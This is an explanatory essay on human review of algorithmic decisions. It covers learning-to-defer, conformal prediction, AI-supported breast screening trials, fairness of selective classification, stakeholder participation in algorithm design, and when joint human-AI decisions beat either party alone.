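If a machine gets 10 percent of its decisions wrong, human review reduces the total number of errors only when the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a correct one. If the machine gets 1 percent wrong, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. A more accurate machine therefore needs a more discerning reviewer, although one who catches a few catastrophic errors may still be worth having.

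Walter, writing before the EU had finished the AI Act, wanted it to require a test of this kind for every high-risk use. The simplest version compares the actual outcomes with those the algorithm would have produced alone. Green would allow oversight where an agency can show that it works, although Walter says Green would abandon it altogether. They differ more over what should follow a failed test. Walter would limit or prohibit human intervention, which would leave the algorithm to decide alone unless some other rule stopped its use. Green would not let an agency rely on the failed safeguard to justify adopting an algorithm.

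Outcomes often cannot show whether a reviewer was right. When a child is removed from home, for example, nobody learns what would have happened if the child had stayed. An agency could get a clearer measure by planting known errors among the recommendations and counting how many its staff catch, a method Mitchell and colleagues suggest for AI agents. Repeating this with the same staff over a year or more would test whether their skills decline.

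Testing Green's claim about false security requires a different experiment. Researchers could show legislators or agency heads the same flawed tool with and without a promise of human review, and see whether the promise makes them more willing to approve it. Disciplinary records could show who is held responsible for mistakes. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system, when the central question is whether the person being judged can understand and challenge the decision. An agency could test this by counting how often a reviewer changes a decision after the person objects, and how often the objection was sound.

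## Dividing the cases between person and machine

If a machine is right 90 percent of the time, a reviewer who checks all its decisions spends most of their time on ones that need no correction. An alternative is to divide the cases beforehand, so that the machine decides those it handles better and a person decides the rest.

Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for something like this in a 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*. Rajpurkar said in a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". He had already worked with the economist Nikhil Agarwal on an experiment in which AI predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average.

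The editorial proposes three ways to separate the roles. In one, the AI prepares the patient's history before the radiologist interprets the scan. In another, the radiologist interprets the scan first and the AI then writes the report. In the third, case allocation, the AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others alone, and they share the rest. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test these arrangements in pilot programmes, because the disappointing results of AI assistance do not prove that separation works better. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

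### Learning to defer

Dividing cases between a person and a machine requires a rule. In 1957 the computer scientist C. K. Chow studied a simple one, under which the machine gives no answer when its confidence is too low. But even then, the machine may be more likely to be right than the person who would take over. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, a method that trains the system on the person's record as well as its own.

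Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard version. Let x be the case, y the correct answer and m the person's answer. A classifier h gives the machine's answer, h(x). A rejector r determines who decides: if r(x) = 0 the machine's answer stands, and if r(x) = 1 the case goes to the person. The combined loss is the average, over all cases, of

(1 − r(x)) × 1[h(x) ≠ y] + r(x) × 1[m ≠ y],

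where 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Only one of the two terms counts in any case, so the loss is simply the share of cases that the pair gets wrong. To make it as small as possible, the classifier should choose the most probable label, and the rejector should defer when

P(m = y | x) ≥ the largest P(y = k | x) over all labels k.

The system defers to the person when the person's chance of being right on the case is at least as high as the probability the model assigns to its most likely class.

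Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a probability of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for fluid around the lung and 0.15 for neither. The radiologist is right about 70 percent of the time on scans like this one. Since 0.70 is more than 0.55, the system defers to the radiologist, and the chance of an error falls from 45 to 30 percent. If the radiologist were right only half the time, the system should use the model's diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

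Suppose 20 of every 100 scans are like this one. On the other 80, the model is right 97 percent of the time and the radiologist 92 percent.

| Who decides | Errors on 80 routine scans | Errors on 20 difficult scans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 2.4 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Radiologist | 6.4 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Machine on routine scans, radiologist on difficult ones | 2.4 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

The radiologist makes more errors than the machine overall, but still improves the result by taking the right fifth of the cases.

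A radiologist's time also costs money. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) includes a cost c for each consultation, so the system defers only if the person is expected to reduce the loss by at least c. In the X-ray example the expected reduction is 0.15, so a cost of 0.20 would leave the scan with the machine. The method can also count a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, and this can change which scans go to a radiologist.

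### Why training needs a substitute loss

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work when the loss is a count of errors, because a small adjustment usually changes no decision and leaves the count the same, and when a decision does change, the count jumps. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that this makes it impractical to minimise the count directly for most kinds of model. Researchers instead minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function designed to lead to the same decisions.

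Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag introduced a widely used one in 2020. It treats "defer" as an extra label. For the X-ray, the network produces four scores, which a standard formula called softmax turns into positive shares that add up to 1. The loss on each training scan is

−log(share of the correct label) − 1[m = y] × log(share of "defer").

The first term falls as the correct label's share rises. The second term falls as the share of "defer" rises, but it counts only on scans that the radiologist got right. The shares must add up to 1, so one can rise only if another falls. Over many scans like the example, the loss is lowest when the four shares are in proportion to 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.70. Dividing each by their sum, 1.70, gives about 0.32, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.41. "Defer" has the largest share, so the scan goes to the radiologist, as the optimal rule requires.

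A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the true error rate. This guarantee assumes that training can choose among all possible functions, but any real network can represent only some of them. Mao and colleagues note that several early surrogates could therefore miss a perfect division of the cases even when the network could represent it. They construct losses that avoid this failure, including for systems that choose among several experts. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to systems that also choose what extra information to obtain for the expert.

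### When the person's skill changes

The standard rule assumes that a person is equally good at a given kind of case all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. If the accuracy of the radiologist in the X-ray example also fell, from 70 percent to 50 percent, the system should defer the difficult scans to the radiologist at nine o'clock and read them itself at noon.

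Mou and colleagues therefore make the rejector depend on time as well as on the case. One version learns a separate deferral score for each position in a work session. Another uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one case to the next and can account for the person's recent mistakes. They tested both on image labelling, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. For an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply late in the session, the recurrent version raised the pair's accuracy from 90.4 to 93.7 percent. When the researchers replayed that annotator's actual answers, the gain was 3.8 points. For another annotator, the gain on real answers was too small to distinguish from chance.

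The method also did better on chest X-rays, but the researchers simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the decline to bring out differences between methods, so the benefit in a hospital could be smaller. A system that stops sending cases to a tired person also stops getting data on that person's performance, so it may not detect a recovery after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally sending that person a case to check. They also warn that employers could use such performance records to monitor staff.

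Deferral can change how well people perform. In the user study in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), participants who received mostly one class of case became less accurate on that class. The study's exploratory analysis suggests that this happened because people were more likely to switch to a wrong answer after a long run of identical answers. A hospital that tests its radiologists on an ordinary mix of scans may therefore misjudge how well they will do on the mix that the system sends them.

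### Giving the person a shorter list

With deferral, each case goes entirely to either the person or the system. With a prediction set, the person decides every case, but the system narrows the options, for example by showing a radiologist "pneumonia or fluid".

The usual method is conformal prediction. The designers take perhaps 1,000 past scans with known diagnoses and look up the probability the model gave to the correct label in each. Suppose this probability was at least 0.20 in 900 of them. For a new scan, the system lists every label with a probability of 0.20 or more. As long as new scans resemble the old ones, the list will contain the correct label about 90 percent of the time. The X-ray in the example gets two labels, while a scan on which the model gives 0.97 to one label gets only that one. The length of the list shows the radiologist how uncertain the model is. The 90 percent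 is an average over all patients, but it can be much lower for a particular group.

The designers must also decide whether the person may choose an answer that is not on the list. Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez tested this in 2024 with 2,751 participants who labelled images. People who had to choose from the list did better than people who were free to ignore it. But the images contained everything relevant to those tasks. A doctor who knows a decisive fact that the model lacks would sometimes need an answer that is not on the list, and a system that allowed only listed answers would then force an error.

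### Breast screening in Sweden

Breast screening is the best-tested example of dividing work by an AI score. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although very few of the women screened have cancer and radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could show which scans need a second reader.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which software called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of scans at each level. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. On scans that scored 8 or more, they looked at the unmarked images first and then saw the software's marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall women for further tests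 if their risk was in the top 1 percent, unless the alarm was obviously false.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results, which add interval cancers: those diagnosed between a normal screening result and the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

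| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers, without a significant increase in false alarms. The main test was whether interval cancers would rise by more than 20 percent, and they did not. They fell by 12 percent, from 93 cases to 82. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this drop as a further benefit, but it could be chance, because the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer cases to 18 percent more.

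The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because sensitivity includes every cancer found at screening, whether or not finding it helps the patient. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining extra cancers were probably ones that the next round would have caught, and finding them early may help. Others may never have caused harm, and doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis.

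MASAI did not use learning to defer. Its score estimated the risk of cancer without comparing the software's accuracy with the radiologist's, and a radiologist still read every scan. The software both sorted the scans and gave advice, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

A Spanish trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) went further by having AI clear low-risk scans with no human reading. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The researchers also had every scan read in the standard way, so they could compare the two strategies on the same 31,301 women. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 64 percent and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But it raised recalls by 15 percent, which failed the trial's test for recalls. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI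 approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate rose from 4.8 to 5.5 percent. That is about seven more recalls for each extra cancer found, and whether it is a good exchange depends on how bad a false alarm is.

### What the system cannot know about the person

To learn when to defer to a person, a system needs past cases with both the person's unaided answer and the correct one. Breast screening can supply these because biopsies and later diagnoses reveal most cancers, but child welfare mostly cannot because the right answer often stays unknown.

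*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a problem that remains even with perfect records. People are often most useful when they have information that the system lacks, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. But the rejector lacks that information too, so it has to rely on the person's average accuracy over cases that it cannot distinguish.

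Suppose that a model is right about 80 percent of one kind of case. In a fifth of these cases, the person has a decisive extra fact and is right 95 percent of the time. In the rest, the person is right 70 percent of the time. The rejector cannot identify the cases with the extra fact, and the person's average is only 75 percent, so it leaves every case to the model and the pair is right 80 percent of the time. If it could identify those cases, the pair would be right 83 percent of the time. More data of the same kind would not close this gap. Nalisnick and colleagues find that the gap does not arise when a system combines the person's answer with the model's, but then the person has to go back to looking at every case.

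### Unequal treatment of groups

A system that keeps only the cases it is confident about can also treat some groups worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied models that abstain when their confidence is low. On all five datasets, abstaining raised average accuracy, but the groups that started with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. In a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, letting the model skip half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 percent for the next-worst.

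This happens when a model relies on a misleading cue. Patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to look for the tube and then confidently miss the fluid in patients who have not yet been treated. Suppose a model is confidently wrong about four such patients, right but unsure about four, and confidently right about two. Its accuracy is 60 percent. If it passes the unsure cases to a radiologist, it keeps four wrong answers and two right ones, and its accuracy falls to 33 percent. The radiologist may do well on those cases but never sees the four patients the model got wrong.

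Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention, abstaining helped all the groups. Such training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and hospitals often lack that information.

Later work has looked at who gets an answer from the model. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so humans more often decide those groups' cases without the model's help. That may harm or protect people in those groups, depending on who decides. Setting a maximum error rate for each group does not remove the difference, because the model then has to abstain more often on groups that are harder for it to predict, as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges.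 *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) reports both the error rate and how often the model answers for each group, since a low error rate may only mean that the model skipped most of the group.

Such gaps are not inevitable. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how pupils will do on mathematics questions. The models abstained on 19 to 22 percent of cases whatever the pupil's gender, but did so more often for older pupils, probably because those pupils faced harder questions. In breast screening, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found no systematic demographic disparities in a Google system tested on 115,973 British mammograms. MASAI did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so it cannot show whether its division of the work served every ethnic group equally well.

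### Cases that nobody reviews

When a machine decides a case alone, the person affected loses whatever protection human review would have given. If software clears a scan by itself, no radiologist can notice a lump it missed, and no individual doctor has made the decision. In the European Union, a hospital that worked this way might also have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR. Allegretto reports that the Spanish researchers call for more work on the legal, safety and ethical questions.

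Supporters of dividing the cases can reply that two tired radiologists miss cancers too. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI alone found 98 percent as many cancers as standard reading by two radiologists. Women might reasonably prefer a machine that is slightly better than a human reader, particularly if the time saved shortens the wait for a biopsy.

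They would still need some assurance that the machine stays that good. When the British researchers ran the Google system at 12 screening sites, its threshold needed recalibrating because the scans differed from the earlier ones. A hospital could have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, but errors this rare are hard to find by sampling. If the software clears 20,000 scans and misses ten cancers, a sample of 500 will usually contain none of them. The hospital would need to read a much larger sample, which would use up some of the time saved, or wait for the interval cancers to appear.

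## The case for building stakeholders' values into the system

Designers choose what a machine predicts, what it tries to achieve and where to set the decision threshold before anyone reviews its decisions or takes over some of its cases. Supporters of participation argue that these early choices shape the results more than any reviewer can, and that stakeholders should therefore help make them. Stakeholders are people with a legitimate interest in the decision, including those who make it and those subject to it.

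Smart Check, a model that Amsterdam built to pick out welfare applications for investigation, shows how much designers decide in advance. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and had it score applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file. Officials also defined fairness as wrongly flagging people from different groups at similar rates. An investigator who received a flagged file could clear the applicant but not change the characteristics or the definition of fairness.

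Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) argue in *WeBuildAI* that technical skill cannot settle such choices, because no calculation shows how much efficiency to give up for a fairer result. Even people who share a principle often disagree about how to measure it. Designers can also misjudge what people want. In Boston, developers of software for scheduling school start times tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other community concerns, and the city dropped the software after protests. Lee and colleagues add that stakeholders know their own needs best and have better reason to accept a rule they helped write.

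### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design, which the computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues began developing in the 1990s, is a general method for building values into technology. Designers identify the people a system will affect, including those who never use it. They ask these people what matters to them, check whether the technology supports it, and repeat these steps as the design changes. For a child-welfare score, they would talk to the families under investigation as well as the call screeners.

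The method treats values as open-ended, so stakeholders have to identify them afresh in each setting (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Lee and colleagues describe a five-step version for algorithms that begins with understanding the stakeholders and ends with testing whether they accept the algorithm, how accurate it is and what effects it has. Other researchers tried this version out on Wikipedia's automated editing programs.

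In that version, however, the designers still interpret what they hear and make the trade-offs themselves. A designer who learns that families want both safety and privacy has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Some researchers therefore try to get the trade-offs directly from stakeholders, as numbers that a system can use. They do this through elicitation, which means finding out what people value by asking them questions or having them choose between cases.

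### A food charity asks its stakeholders

Lee and colleagues tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. When a shop or canteen has food about to expire, a dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and 20 percent of the organisations received 70 percent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how much extra driving a fairer distribution would justify.

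The researchers worked with 23 participants over a year, counting a couple who took part together as one. The participants were the three staff members who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and earlier interviews suggested that they generally knew nothing about how the food reached them. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

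The researchers drew up a list of eight factors from earlier interviews, including travel time, an organisation's size, the poverty rate in the area it serves, and how long ago it last received a donation. Each participant then saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which should get the food.

### From choices to a utility function

A utility function gives each option a score for how good a person considers it. The simplest kind is a weighted sum,

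u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... ,

where each x is a factor, such as poverty or travel time, and each w is the weight the person gives it. People find it hard to state their weights, but it is possible to estimate them from their choices. A common way to do this uses the logistic choice formula, which says that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))),

where e is about 2.718. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and it approaches 100 percent as A's lead grows. The formula therefore allows for people who sometimes choose the option they usually like less.

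Suppose a volunteer twice chooses between two organisations. In the first choice, A serves an area with 40 percent poverty and is 30 minutes away, while B serves an area with 20 percent poverty and is 10 minutes away. The volunteer chooses A. In the second, C serves an area with 30 percent poverty and is 50 minutes away, while D serves an area with 20 percent poverty and is 10 minutes away. The volunteer chooses D.

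One possible set of weights adds 0.8 for every ten points of poverty and subtracts 0.5 for every ten minutes of driving. A then scores 4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.5 = 1.7, and B scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1. The difference is 0.6, so the formula gives a 65 percent chance of choosing A. Another set adds 0.4 for poverty and subtracts 0.8 for driving.

| | Weights 0.8 and −0.5 | Weights 0.4 and −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
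| Probability of choosing A over B | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Probability of choosing D over C | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Probability of both answers | 0.50 | 0.29 |

The first set of weights makes the volunteer's answers more likely, so it is the better estimate. A computer adjusts the weights until all the answers together are as probable as possible. The resulting weights are also easy to interpret. With weights of 0.8 on poverty and −0.5 on driving time, the volunteer would accept 16 more minutes of driving to reach an area where poverty is ten points higher.

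Lee and colleagues used a similar formula, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. They also asked participants to write a scoring rule by hand, and let those who had changed their minds answer new pairs. The 15 participants who stayed to the end then compared their two models on cases where the models disagreed, without knowing which was which. Ten chose the model fitted to their answers and five chose their own rule. One man kept his rule even after learning that the fitted model had predicted 90 percent of his answers on new pairs and his rule only 76 percent. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

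### Letting the models vote

When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. An organisation gets more points the higher a model ranks it, and the system adds up the points. Any rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking is a form of aggregation.

Almost all participants thought some groups should have more say than others. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46 percent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Each of the three staff members therefore had about 15 percent of the votes, and each of the six donors had less than 2 percent. Most donors agreed that donors should count least, because their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. The system shows the twelve highest-ranked organisations to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

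The researchers tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018, comparing its choices with the dispatchers'. One of their measures was the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
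| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Drives became slightly shorter, although the charity had feared that a fairer distribution would lengthen them. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the stakeholders' values. Choosing organisations at random gave an even more equal distribution, with a Gini index of 32. The dispatchers' choices were uneven partly because they tended to remember organisations they had used recently, and almost any program that draws on the whole list would correct that. The move towards poorer areas is better evidence, because random choice would not have produced it. But Lee and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with one designed by the charity's staff alone, which might have done just as well. The test also left out the dispatcher, who can ignore the ranking in practice.

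Participation corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. Some of the volunteers' models gave just as much weight to the recipients' needs. If the staff had designed the algorithm alone, they might have built their assumption into it.

### Asking about ends instead of means

The food charity's participants compared individual deliveries. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* that asking people to make such comparisons confuses means with ends. Which patient gets a particular heart is a means, and the ends are results such as fewer deaths on the waiting list.

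The distinction matters because American transplant policy is moving towards scores that add up a patient's traits. Such a score already ranks patients waiting for lungs, and officials are considering one for hearts. To set the weights, officials ask people to compare traits, such as whether blood type or distance should count for more. Someone who wants to prevent deaths may not know what weight on blood type would prevent the most, because giving a heart to one patient affects everyone else in the queue. Zilberstein and colleagues would ask people only which results they want, and have a computer find the policy that best achieves them.

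Their questions compare two imaginary transplant systems on six outcomes:

- the years of life gained per donated heart
- the share of patients still waiting who survive a year
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities
- the transplant rate for people who are biologically hard to match
- the distance hearts travel

In one question, option B has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list than option A, but 55 fewer transplants for people from disadvantaged communities. The participant picks A or B, or says the two are too close to call.

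The study also uses a weighted sum, but its program uses each answer to rule out weights rather than assigning the answer a probability. If someone prefers B, the program discards the weights under which A would score clearly higher. It then chooses a question that divides the remaining possibilities, as a good player does in twenty questions. If up to 30 such questions do not narrow the weights enough, a slower procedure eliminates the remaining candidates, with a guarantee on accuracy if the person answers consistently.

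Twenty-six people finished, answering an average of about 40 questions each, and another 22 gave up. The researchers recruited from academic communities, and 14 of the 26 had doctorates. On average, the participants gave 37 percent of the weight to years of life gained, 28 percent to survival on the waiting list and only 4 percent to distance. Their fitted weights predicted about 76 percent of their answers to ten further questions. Language models that were also given some participants' written explanations predicted those participants' answers no better than the weighted sum did.

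The researchers then used the averaged weights to design a policy. A program used records from January to March 2019 to work out which allocations would have been best in hindsight. A neural network learned to imitate those allocations using only what was known when each heart arrived. In a simulation of the following nine months, they compared the network with the current rules and with a simple alternative that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life.

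| | Current rules | Most years gained | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival while waiting | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplanted within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 |
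| Score as a share of the best possible | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The last row compares each policy with one that has perfect knowledge of the future, using the participants' own weights. This measure favours the new policy, the only one of the three built to maximise it. The simple alternative reached 92 percent without consulting anyone, so most of the gain over the current rules came from concentrating on years of life. The participants' other values mainly added a higher transplant rate for people from disadvantaged communities. The years of life are statistical predictions, and nobody has yet used the new policy for real patients.

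Asking people only about ends also leaves out their values about means. Some people think that the patient who has waited longest has a claim to the next heart, even if someone else would gain more years from it. Others would object to a policy that achieved good overall results by passing over older patients. The six outcomes include transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, but none measures whether hearts went to those who had waited longest or how older patients fared, so participants who care about either can't express it. An agency could address this by asking people which rules a policy must never break, then looking for the best results within those rules.

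### Consultation without power

Critics worry more about what happens to stakeholders' answers than about how the questions are asked. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which consulting people makes a project look legitimate without giving them any control over it. Some cities, for example, require planners to hold workshops with residents before approving a building project, but the planners can ignore what residents tell them and still get the permit.

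Sloane and colleagues give reasons to expect the same of AI. Consultations are usually short and cost money, whereas companies profit from software by spreading it to new places at little extra cost. A company may consult people in one city and then sell the product in many others without consulting anyone there. Many people also contribute to AI without consent or pay, for example when they label images to prove to a website that they are human. Sloane and colleagues want designers to form long-term partnerships with communities, but doubt that this is possible in much of the industry.

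The worry that people can be consulted without gaining power is older than AI. In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein published a "ladder" of citizen participation, which *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes as a measure of how much power passes to citizens. Consultation ranks well below the top. *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts how American companies in the 1970s and 1980s involved office workers in designing office technology. The products improved, but the workers were unlikely to gain any power.

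A fixed set of options can also limit what people can say. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, studied San Francisco's system for assigning pupils to schools. Families could rank any of the city's 72 elementary schools, and an algorithm followed their rankings as far as it could. But a parent without a car could not realistically choose a school across the city, and the form had no place to ask for a school bus or a better school nearby. The schools remained segregated, and in 2018 the district voted to replace the system. Asking people to choose between pairs of options has the same limit. A participant in the heart study could choose between two ways of allocating donor hearts but could not ask for a campaign to recruit more donors.

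Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check supports the critics in one respect, because the council the city consulted could change the model but not prevent its trial. In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients and their advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It thought that using age was discriminatory and that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables, then tried the model on real applicants in 2023.

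Supporters of participation can answer that the Participation Council still made a difference. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the alderman in charge ended the project in November 2023 because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Elected councillors, who shared many of the Participation Council's concerns, later backed that decision. Sloane and colleagues also see a place for consultation, but ask that designers adapt it to each setting and pay people for their work. Robertson and Salehi accept that eliciting preferences can build trust where stakeholders have roughly equal power, and suggest adding public discussion and letting people influence the system's rules as well as its results.

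Supporters can also point out that some methods make participants' answers harder to ignore. In the food charity's system, participants' models vote directly, without a designer interpreting them first, and the dispatcher sees how each group ranked every suggested organisation. One volunteer found that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. This made her trust the charity less, but she hoped that its staff would see the difference and reconsider. The exercise exposed a disagreement that the charity might otherwise never have noticed. But the charity chose to run the exercise and is not obliged to keep using the algorithm.

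A right to reject a system would give stakeholders real power, but it could also harm them. Smart Check's project manager told the journalists that he doubted the Participation Council would ever have approved it. Without the model, Amsterdam's caseworkers would keep choosing whom to investigate, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. According to the Pulitzer Center account, an early version of the model was more likely to wrongly flag migrants and men, while the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. A council with a veto would need to see the records of both the model and the existing procedure, because rejecting the model means keeping that procedure.

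## Does the joint decision beat the better party alone?

A joint decision achieves complementarity when it is more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. Without complementarity, an agency that cared only about accuracy would do better to leave the decision to the more accurate party.

Suppose that a caseworker and a model each give a yes-or-no answer on the same 100 applications.

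| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 70 | 10 |
| Caseworker wrong | 15 | 5 |

The caseworker is right 80 times and the model 85 times. They disagree on 25 applications, and a caseworker who picked the right answer in every disagreement would be right 95 times.

Real caseworkers will sometimes pick the wrong one. Let a be the share of the model's 15 sole successes that the caseworker accepts. Let b be the share of the 10 cases only the caseworker got right in which they keep their own answer and so correct the model's error. If the caseworker never changes an answer that the model agrees with, the number of correct decisions is

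70 + 15a + 10b,

which beats the model's 85 only if

15a + 10b > 15.

A caseworker who settled disagreements by tossing a coin would be right 82.5 times on average, better than the caseworker alone but worse than the model. The model is right in 15 of the 25 disagreements, so the caseworker has to pick the right answer in more than 60 percent of them to improve on the model. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, the joint decision is right 88 times. If b falls to 0.3, it is right 85 times, so paying for the review gains nothing over using the model alone.

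### Seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this condition. Suppose the AI is more accurate and people change their answers only when it disagrees. The joint decision then beats both parties exactly when people's correct overrides outnumber their mistaken ones, which the paper calls human correction. In the example, this means 10b > 15(1 − a), the same inequality rearranged. If the person is more accurate, the advice they accept has to fix more errors than it causes.

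The proof only counts cases, so it needs no assumptions about how people reason or whether their errors resemble the AI's. Applying the condition requires a known right answer and a record of what the person thought before seeing the AI's answer. An agency can therefore use the condition to diagnose a trial it has already run, but not to predict the result of a new one.

Campagner and colleagues applied the condition to seven datasets in which clinicians answered alone, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The last two columns below follow from their counts.

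| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Joint decision | AI's sole successes accepted (a) | AI's errors corrected (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart tracings (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, risk of bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflamed lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
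| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

The joint decision beat both parties in the last three studies, where the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the first four, the AI was more accurate, and the joint decision fell between the two.

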